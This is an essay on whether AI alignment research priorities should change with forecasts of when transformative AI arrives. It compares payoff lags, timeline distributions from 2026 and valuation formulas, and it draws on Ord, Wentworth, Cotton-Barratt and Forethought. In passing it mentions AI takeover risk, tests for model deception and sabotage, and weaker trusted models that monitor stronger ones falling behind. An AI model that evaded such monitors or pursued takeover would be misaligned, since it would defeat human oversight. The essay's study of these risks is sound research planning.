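# Should alignment research priorities depend on AI timelines? Planning across possible dates, and what AI labour does to theoretical progress

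## The question and its background

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they don't. Researchers disagree about when AI will be powerful enough to change civilisation. Some expect this within a year or so, and others in the 2040s or later. Their projects differ widely in how long they take to become useful, which raises the question of whether researchers who expect an early date should work on different things from those who expect a late one.

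Suppose a mathematician is offered two projects. One is to spend five years building a theory of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, which might eventually explain why some AI systems would stay under human control and others would not. The other is to spend six months designing tests that show whether current models deceive their users. If powerful AI arrives in two years, the theory will come too late, but the tests might catch a problem. If it arrives in fifteen years, today's models and the tests for them will be long out of use, and the theory may be what everyone needs. Nobody knows which of these will happen.

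### Kinds of alignment research and how long they take

The payoff lag of a piece of research is the time from its start to its first practical effect. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a lag of about five years for books, which covers planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication, and a year or more before the book changes much. He lists foundational research, PhDs and the founding of new fields among the other kinds of work that take years to pay off. Lags in alignment research range from much shorter than five years to much longer, and any figure for a typical lag is a rough guess.

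Work on current models is the fastest. Researchers write tests for deception or sabotage, run them on a new model and give the developer the results, sometimes within weeks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, and Anthropic included METR's summary in the document it published about the model. The tasks measured how much the model could speed up AI research. METR did not assess the model's alignment, but a test for deception can run on a similar schedule.

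New training methods for current models can take much longer to develop than tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer. This method took about five years to go from a 2017 paper on video games and simulated robots to ChatGPT.

Interpretability researchers try to work out which of a model's internal computations produce a given answer. A new technique could plausibly take two to five years to develop, because researchers have to show that it works on a small model, get it to work on a large one, and then do the trickier work of checking that the pattern it identifies drives the model's behaviour.

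Theoretical alignment researchers look for definitions, theorems and explanations that bear on whether AI systems will do what people intend. Part of their work is learning theory, the mathematics of how a system that has learned from some situations will behave in new ones. A typical goal would be a theorem giving the conditions under which a model that behaved well throughout training will keep behaving well after release. Researchers usually start by proving such theorems for systems far simpler than real ones, so perhaps five to ten years pass before a developer can use one.

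Agent foundations, another branch of theoretical alignment research, is even further from use in products. It studies idealised agents, their decisions and their goals. Researchers ask, for example, what it means for an agent to have a goal, or whether an agent that could rewrite itself would still let people switch it off. Much of this work is a search for the right definitions, and it's hard to predict how long that will take. One of the field's best-known results, logical induction, dates from 2016 and shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Ten years later, it has no known use in training commercial models. A lag of ten years or more seems a fair estimate for agent foundations, and some projects will never produce anything useful.

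Researchers can write theorems from either branch in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions. The computer can't check whether a definition of "goal" matches what people are worried about.

### What a timeline forecast contains

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated threshold. A full forecast is a probability distribution over years, usually with a long tail of late dates. Ord's threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example because it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or because it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached, since the transition will probably disrupt anything that would come to fruition later.

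Forecasters who seem to disagree widely about timelines sometimes have different thresholds in mind. In a discussion of AI taking over remote work on a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu asked whether that meant everything people can do remotely or only most of it. His fellow guest Ege Erdil meant literally everything, and estimated that it was about 30 years away.

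The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used an equally demanding threshold. In April and May the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a median year of 2050. Because that year assumes the event happens this century, the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than 50%. AI could also double the pace of technological progress years before it outperformed strong professionals in every occupation, so someone who expects transformative AI in the 2030s need not disagree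 with the panel.

Even with the threshold fixed, a single year leaves out most of a forecast. Ord reproduces the March 2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and among the best-known people to expect powerful AI soon. It is a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

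Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. So even Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting the AI in question early, gave a 37% chance that it would come after January 2033. The theory of agents would be ready in 2031, more than a year before that. Going by the median alone, the mathematician would ignore this chance and drop the theory.

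Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Someone who holds it can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord suspects that much of the public argument about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. He calls a wide distribution like this "broad timelines" and argues for planning with the whole of it.

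For convenience, people still talk about short, medium and long timelines, which here mean arrival within about two, ten or twenty years. The meanings of these terms have changed. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recounts that before ChatGPT came out, "short" meant ten to twenty years.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Kokotajlo's March distribution is already out of date. His group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts in April, August and November, and moved the dates earlier each time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,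 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

The large shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%. That threshold is close to the one in the March distribution.

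Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

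*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and bigger training runs, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff, in informal reports, put the figure at about twelve. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence,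 AI well beyond human experts, within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also covers only one company.

Still, AI progress had been outpacing forecasts all year. In January, Cotra guessed that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra reported that the record had risen from about five hours to about twelve, and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. The twelve-hour estimate had an error range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI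 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much.

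Earlier in 2026, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's results in mathematics were a large part of why he changed his mind, because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence on well-defined problems.

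Erdil's forecast has moved less. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether, once AI does AI research with a fixed stock of chips, each improvement would make the next one easier for a long stretch or the process would soon fizzle out. Kokotajlo puts the chance that such a loop yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

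There are other reasons to keep some probability on late dates. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July, Wiblin (2026) brought his forecast forward by about a year but still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. One reason he gave was that companies train AI on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting skill may not carry over to messy work. He describes a Stockholm café whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months under an AI manager, though he adds that most new cafés fail under human managers too. METR's later finding does little to settle whether the skill carries over, because the only measurement METR could publish in support of the doubling was an index built from benchmarks, which mostly consist of clean, well-specified tasks.

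Informed forecasts in late 2026 therefore range from 2027 to about 2050, and differing thresholds explain only part of the gap. The forecasts are also unstable. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier by a year or more between August and November, a shorter period than the mathematician would need to finish the tests.

### Two separate questions

Suppose the theory still takes five years to pay off and the tests still take six months. Does the arrival date then change which project is worth more, and by how much? As with any slow project with an unknown deadline, the answer depends on how likely each possible date is and on how much each project would achieve if it finished in time.

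AI may shorten these lags, though, which reflect research done almost entirely by people. If AI labour can do five years of theory in one, there may be enough time to finish the theory even before a date that had looked too early. The speed-up might also be a reason to postpone the theory and let faster AI workers do it later. In both cases, the mathematician needs to know how much of the work AI can speed up, which a forecast of the arrival date doesn't include.

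## How an arrival date changes the value of a research project

To compare the theory with the tests, the mathematician can estimate what each would achieve at every possible arrival date, then average the estimates, giving likelier dates more weight. As a formula, the value of a project is

V = Σ p(t) × L(t) × B(t)

where the sum runs over the possible dates t. The forecast supplies p(t), the probability that transformative AI arrives at t. The benefit, B(t), is how much useful work the project has delivered by then. Leverage, L(t), is how much good a given amount of useful work does if t turns out to be the real date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, also keeps leverage apart from probability, though there the word covers lateness too. Estimates of leverage at different dates vary a lot, so the examples below hold it constant.

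Suppose the finished theory is worth three times as much as the tests at their best. On short timelines, the tests deliver 1 unit of benefit and the theory delivers nothing. On medium and long timelines, the theory delivers 3. The tests deliver only 0.2 on medium timelines, because most of them no longer fit the models in use by then, and nothing on long ones. If the mathematician gives short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the tests are worth 0.38 (0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) and the theory 2.1 (0.7 × 3). With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the tests are worth 0.83 and the theory 0.6, so the mathematician should switch to the tests.

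The date in this formula should be the deadline for having an effect, so Ord uses transformative AI as the threshold. When a reader of *Broad Timelines* complained that this threshold was too vague to measure, Ord replied that a forecaster who used a more precise one, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI development.

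### The discount for late payoff

The formula becomes much simpler if a project delivers all its value after its payoff lag. The project is then worth its value with no deadline multiplied by the chance that AI arrives after the lag. Ord applies this to writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, and a book takes about five years to have an effect, so it keeps about 80% of its value. This treats a late book as worthless, which is a little too pessimistic.

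Ord once gave more weight to the argument that a project might finish too late to be useful. He hesitated to start *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because AI might be too close, and after it came out he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he overrated the argument. The fact that the book came out in time is only weak evidence that he did, because a project with a 20% chance of finishing too late will usually finish in time.

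The discount is much larger under forecasts of earlier arrival. Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution had a median of 2030, so a book begun that month and taking effect in March 2031 would have lost slightly more than half its value. A ten-year project in agent foundations would have lost about three quarters, because Ord's breakdown of the distribution by presidential term leaves only about a 27% probability of arrival after March 2036.

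Lifland and colleagues report that by August, Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the automated coder were the deadline, a project that paid off in January 2035 would keep a fifth of its value. The real deadline probably comes later, so the true discount would be smaller. But the group's November forecasts are for AI better than top experts at virtually everything, which is much closer to a real deadline, and they put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. On those numbers, a project started now loses about half its value if it takes thirteen months.

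A slow project can still be the best choice after a large discount if it was far better to begin with. A project that keeps half its value must start out more than twice as good as a rival that produces results at once, and one that keeps a fifth must start out more than five times as good. Ord thinks a person's best option is quite often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that even a 50% loss is easy to accept if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact.

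Multiples that large deserve some suspicion because the person estimating them usually wants to do the project. Slow, ambitious research is also the most likely to fail for reasons unrelated to AI timelines. If a theory would be worth ten times as much as the tests but has a one in ten chance of working, its expected value is no higher than that of the tests, even before any discount for lateness.

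### Doing the work now or later

So far the mathematician has been choosing between projects to start today, but could also put off the theory. In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord looked at how the value of work depends on when people do it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Ord described five effects, and only one, which he called nearsightedness, favours waiting.

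People see a distant problem less clearly than a close one. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer, then learns that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The choice was reasonable at the time, but someone who started later would have known better what to work on, and better tools might have made the work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so safety methods closely tailored to the AI systems of 2014 were probably tailored to the wrong ones.

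Course setting means working out what a community should be doing and getting it to change direction. This work is worth more the earlier it happens, because a community that is training the wrong kind of specialist wastes less if it finds out in its second year than in its tenth. Self-improvement is also worth more early, because a person who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than one who gets it at 50. Ord includes organisations in self-improvement, and counts making them less likely to collapse as an important form of it.

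Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, such as by investing money or recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected a movement to grow by at least 10% a year until it had reached the people most easily interested, and he warned that growing too fast could change its values or make it collapse. The benefit depends heavily on the arrival date, because at 10% a year a community grows about twelvefold in 26 years, threefold in twelve, and by only a fifth in two.

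The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps in a project that must come one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many are hired. If preventing a risk takes a long chain of discoveries, someone has to start early, because many researchers arriving in the final year would get in one another's way. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of the other effects. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, but software projects are a poor guide to how long it takes to develop a new theory of agents.

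Ord concluded that over the following decade people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the field or help with fundraising. These exceptions fit his conclusion because such research is useful for steering the community or making it larger.

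Ord's advice to put off specific research assumed that AI would arrive late. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median year for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among those who were leading AI researchers, and inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the survey's date, but the wait has shrunk from 26 years to 12. The decade he set aside for preparation is over, so by his own reasoning specific research now deserves a larger share of the effort. Someone who expects AI in 2028 has even less reason to spend time on recruiting. The date changes only the relative sizes of the five effects.

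Ord's essay has no formulas. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, supplied one in a direct reply:

v = p × n / r

Here v is the value of a little extra work on AI safety for one scenario, such as AI within 20 years, and p is the probability of that scenario. To allow for nearsightedness, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work that will be done on the problem before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt divides by r because nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, going from 10 researcher-years to 20 adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 200, so an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the first case.

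Only people working now can help if AI comes soon, which is a reason to do specific research early that Ord's essay did not give. But in a second version of the model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done today attracts more work later. With his colleagues' median guesses, the advantage then moved from the earlier scenario to the later one.

### Wentworth's argument that dates mostly don't matter

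Forecasts may matter less to research choices than all this suggests. In August 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) that researchers choosing what to work on can ignore most differences between timelines.

Wentworth starts by estimating that, at any given moment, a team could take the best alignment idea available, build it, run basic tests and deploy it within about 18 months. He thinks six months would probably be enough, but adds a year because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. He reasons that a complicated software project takes about 18 months under competent management, and that when one takes longer, the engineers have usually run into an unsolved research problem.

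People should therefore switch to deploying the current best idea only when AI is about 18 months away. Until then, whether AI is five years away or fifty, they should look for better ideas and improve their basic understanding of the problem. Experiments may be the best way to improve that understanding, so Wentworth doesn't conclude that everyone should do theory.

He makes a similar argument about people, with a longer cutoff. A brilliant student may need three to five years of training before making important progress, while an experienced researcher can contribute at once but may have little room left to improve. If AI is more than about five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring.

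Both cutoffs are short, and most forecasters in 2022 were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Wentworth concluded that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival but changes few decisions.

The discount for late payoff lets us check this. Suppose the chance of AI arriving is the same every year. A project then keeps a share of its value equal to 2^(−lag / median wait), so a project whose lag equals the median wait keeps half. The table shows how many times as valuable a slow project has to be, if finished in time, to match one that pays off immediately.

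| Median wait for AI | Project with a 5-year lag | Project with a 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 | 32 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 2 |
| 30 years | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 years | 1.04 | 1.1 |

Real forecasts aren't this smooth, but the table supports much of what Wentworth says. Someone who moves from a median of 100 years to one of 30 has almost no reason to change projects, but moving from 10 years to 2 can rule out a ten-year project that had looked excellent. The table also shows how much depends on the lags being short. With a ten-year lag, a project loses half its value if the median is 10 years and 7% if it is 100.

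### What the replies dispute

The most important disagreement in the comments was about those lags. A commenter called sudo pointed out that some alignment research, such as defining agency, has a large expected benefit but is unlikely to produce it without a long period of work. Wentworth replied that the foundational work that matters mostly solves problems that block many different approaches at once, so each solution is useful to somebody soon after it appears. His own work on abstraction grew out of agent foundations but might also help people building interpretability tools. If he is right, theory produces useful results along the way, and a mathematician would lose only the later ones if AI arrived early.

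There is little evidence of such instalments so far. Logical induction still has no known use in commercial models, and even reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five years to reach ChatGPT. Wentworth could answer that much of that time was spent solving research problems, which his estimate of 18 months excludes. But the mathematician has to count that time, because a theory that needs five more years of research before anyone can use it has a five-year lag.

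Daniel Paleka, another commenter, argued that the arrival date is evidence about what kind of AI will arrive. AI that arrives within ten years will probably resemble current models, but AI that arrives in ten to thirty years may not, and interpretability methods built for transformers might then fail completely. Wentworth agreed that this matters but thought people should ask directly which design will arrive first. He said dates and designs are correlated, but the design influences the date, not the reverse. Adam Jermyn countered that the date can influence the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AI would take longer, and the delay would give researchers time to find more efficient designs.

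The choice of project doesn't depend on who is right about cause. B(t) is a project's benefit if AI arrives at t, so if AI that arrives late tends to have an unfamiliar design, work on transformers is worth less at late dates. Wentworth's suggestion is still good advice for anyone who can forecast designs directly, because the date adds much less information once the design is known.

Jacob Cannell objected that the time to influence a technology ends long before the technology works. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their early designs. If AI is less than ten years away, Cannell reasoned, most of the theory behind it already exists, and someone starting a research career that needs five years to produce anything will be too late. If AI is less than five years away, the best plan may be to become an engineer or get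 close to the people building the system. On this view, theoretical work would have a longer lag, because the theory has to be ready before the winning team begins. How much longer depends on whether the theory must shape the design of the AI or can help check a system that already exists.

Dates probably matter more for policy than for technical work. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in the same comments that policy people find timelines quite relevant to their decisions, and worried that readers would apply a claim about alignment research to everything. Wentworth asked for examples, and one that came up was buying up AI chips or chip makers. Wentworth answered that chip makers would respond by raising prices within months and production within about two years, and that new companies would enter the market within about five. Such a purchase makes sense only if AI is very close, so here too the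 difference between 30 and 100 years doesn't matter.

Other policy choices depend on differences of a few years. A relationship built with a particular administration in 2030 may be worthless by 2036, whereas a theorem proved in 2030 will still be true. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says there is no point in starting a European alternative to American AI projects if AI is two years away, but that it could be the most important thing to do if AI is ten years away. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who need time to rise to positions where they could affect AI policy.

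*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply post, accepts most of Wentworth's premises but rejects the conclusion. It gives about a 5% chance that AI starts to improve itself explosively within five years, and a further 10% chance in the five years after that. Because there might be as little as five years left, it concludes that mentoring and research that needs many hours of sequential work are worth less. Explosive self-improvement alone would lower the value of a five-year project by only about 5%, which rarely changes a choice. But the post also allows for other fast routes to AI within five years, and the more likely those are, the larger the reduction.

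Since then, forecasts have undermined Wentworth's conclusion more than any of the replies have. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well outdo top experts before 2028, which is within Wentworth's 18 months. On Wentworth's premises, anyone who agrees should already be putting much of their effort into deploying the best available ideas. Ord puts the chance of AI within three years at only 10%, and for anyone who shares his forecast, the same premises still favour long-term research. But his 1 in 5 chance within five years is enough to affect decisions about training people.

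### When a date changes the ranking

A slow project beats a fast one if its advantage in benefit is larger than its disadvantage in timing. Write b for a project's benefit if it finishes in time, and S for the chance that AI arrives after it pays off. The slow project is worth more when

b(slow) / b(fast) > S(fast) / S(slow)

If two projects have the same lag, the right-hand side is 1 whatever the forecast. An early date may halve the value of two five-year theories, but it gives a theorist no reason to prefer either. The date also doesn't affect a choice between two tests that will both be ready in six months, unless AI might arrive sooner than that. The ranking can change when the lags differ by years and the forecast gives AI a substantial chance of arriving after one project is ready but before the other is. It can also change when the benefit depends on the date, as with interpretability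 methods that only work on transformers or plans that need a particular government.

A loss shared by all the projects can still affect choices outside research. Ivan Vendrov suggested, in reply to Wentworth, that people discuss timelines so much because many of them are deciding whether to work on AI safety at all, and they far outnumber the researchers choosing an approach. Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. Tristan Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (2022) models a funder who goes from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones, and changes the spending plan to match. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs, the new plan does 40% more good than the old one would have. The gain is 20% for a funder who moves in the opposite direction, and small changes in confidence make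 little difference.

The mathematician can likewise ignore most changes in the forecast. If the theory would be worth four times as much as the tests, and the tests keep their value, the theory remains the better choice until the chance of AI within five years reaches about 75%.

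## Whether early-arrival scenarios deserve extra weight

These comparisons treat a unit of useful work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Many people who work on AI risk think such work is worth more if AI arrives soon, because few people are ready, the danger is greater, and today's researchers have some influence over the companies building AI. If they are right, researchers should give early scenarios more weight than probability alone would justify.

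The extra weight could easily change the mathematician's choice. If useful work does three times as much good when AI arrives within five years, the 75% threshold falls to 50%, because only the tests would be ready in time to do that extra good.

### Neglect, danger and influence

The argument from neglect assumes diminishing returns. The first researchers on a problem take the easiest useful projects, so an extra researcher adds more when few others have worked on it. Roughly 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, though these counts miss many academics. Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That looks too low for the whole field, though the field is small.

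Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. It treats the value of extra work as inversely proportional to the total work people will do on the problem. If the field has always grown by 20% a year and continues to, the total by the end of 2035 will be 4.3 times the total by the end of 2027 (1.2^8). An hour of equally relevant work then does 4.3 times as much good in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. The ratio is 2.1 with 10% growth and 6 with 25%.

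Returns may diminish more slowly than this. If the benefit rises with the square root of total work, the 4.3 shrinks to 2.1, and if returns don't diminish at all, neglect gives early scenarios no advantage. The calculation also assumes that a person can offer the same amount of work at either date. If a fund grows as fast as the field does, it can pay for the same share of total work in 2035 as in 2027, so it loses nothing by waiting.

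Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable now because these areas are neglected, and thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. For example, if the chance of finishing too late reduces a book's expected value by 20%, neglect matters more than lateness when direct work now is worth over 1.25 times as much as the same work later.

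Early arrival is probably more dangerous. Forethought expects that if AI automates AI research soon, it will improve faster afterwards than if it does so later. One reason is that AI will probably automate software research first, and better software speeds up further progress sooner than better chip designs or new chip factories do. Another is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. When AI improves quickly, governments have less time to react, and the weaker, trusted models that developers use to monitor stronger ones soon fall behind. However, today's models learn a detailed understanding of human values from human text, which may make them easier to train safely than whatever replaces them.

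However, research doesn't always make the most difference in the most dangerous scenarios. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will expect it mainly in unusually fast scenarios, and should concentrate on those. But someone who thinks it is very likely may do better to concentrate on later scenarios, which offer a better chance of success.

An S-shaped curve, the logistic, can represent both cases. On this curve, a little extra effort reduces the risk by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk before the effort. If the risk is 30% when AI arrives early and 15% when it arrives late, the effort reduces risk about 1.6 times as much in the early scenario. If the risks are 95% and 70%, it reduces risk about 4.4 times as much in the late one. These figures are only illustrative, but people who agree that early arrival is more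 dangerous can still disagree about which scenario to prioritise.

The claim about influence is strongest for technical researchers. Many of them work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so a company may adopt a new safety method quickly. By 2035 a government or a Chinese company might run the leading project, and the same researchers would find it harder to influence. Ord adds that people who warn about AI risk might have lost credibility by then, because many years would have passed without the changes they talked about.

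It is also easier to plan for AI that arrives soon. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post from the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that people can already name the companies, countries, training techniques and political leaders likely to be involved.

People in AI safety may have more influence on policy later. Delaney notes that many of them are still junior and will have more senior jobs in ten years. The Trump administration may also be unusually unlikely to accept their advice on regulation. If so, a later arrival would give them a better chance with another government.

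### Forethought's three scenarios

Even if early work reduces more risk, the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future that follows is. In Forethought's January 2026 note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill say they think earlier discussions neglected this. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If transformative AI arrives by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it. Few governments or industries outside software will have adopted much AI by then, and no binding international agreement will cover the most powerful systems. The AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money well in time. There will also be little time to use human-level AI for safety research before superintelligence arrives.

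By 2035, the United States is still the more likely leader, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. People have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as the models of early 2026, and to suffer from its propaganda and misinformation.

By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had twenty more years to save money and learn, although it may struggle to spend the money well if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China. AI probably improves more slowly after automating its own research, so people may get to use a lot of human-level AI labour while it improves.

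Forethought then separates two ways to improve the long-term future. Let P be the probability of avoiding AI takeover, and F the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is P × F. A project can raise either number:

- takeover impact = (increase in P) × F
- trajectory impact = P × (increase in F)

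Technical alignment research mostly has takeover impact. A project that makes it harder to use AI to seize a country has trajectory impact, because it improves a future in which people have kept control of AI. Some projects have both kinds of impact, but the note treats the two separately for simplicity.

### What avoiding takeover is worth at each date

To compare takeover impact across the scenarios, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated F by multiplying probabilities. They assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from reaching a near-best future, and listed conditions for getting there. Each probability in the table is conditional on people avoiding AI takeover and meeting the conditions in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first, then MacAskill's.

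| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No major failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
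| Published estimate of F | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

"Good enough" values are those that would lead people to near-best values after enough careful reflection. MacAskill's figures in that row are low partly because he takes seriously the possibility that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism qualify. Failures of reflection include fixing society's values too early, and failures of bargaining include threats between groups that could have made a deal. Taylor and MacAskill also included a fifth factor for everything else a near-best future needs, but they set it to 1 throughout because they had no strong view on how it changes with the date.

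Taylor's reasoning for the first row explains why the middle date does best. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and, if that happens, a 22% chance of a coup or similar seizure of power. China has a 10% chance of the same advantage and, if it gets it, a 50% chance that power ends up in very few hands. The combined risk is about 24%, most of it from the United States. By 2045 the American coup risk has fallen to 7%, because AI improves more slowly and institutions are better prepared, but China's chance of dominance has risen to 50%, so most of the risk comes from China.

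The estimates of F can help a researcher choose between dates. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. On Taylor's figures, that is worth 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, where F is 0.21, the researcher would have to lower the risk by 1.29 points. So 2027 has higher leverage only for someone who can reduce risk by over 29% more in that scenario than in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, the reduction must be about 55% larger (0.068 / 0.044 ≈ 1.55).

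The same calculation favours 2035 over 2045 unless someone can reduce risk by 93% more at the later date on Taylor's numbers, or 58% more on MacAskill's. The 93% should be about 75%, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note. Rounding has much less effect on the comparison with 2027, where the unrounded figures are 31% and 56%.

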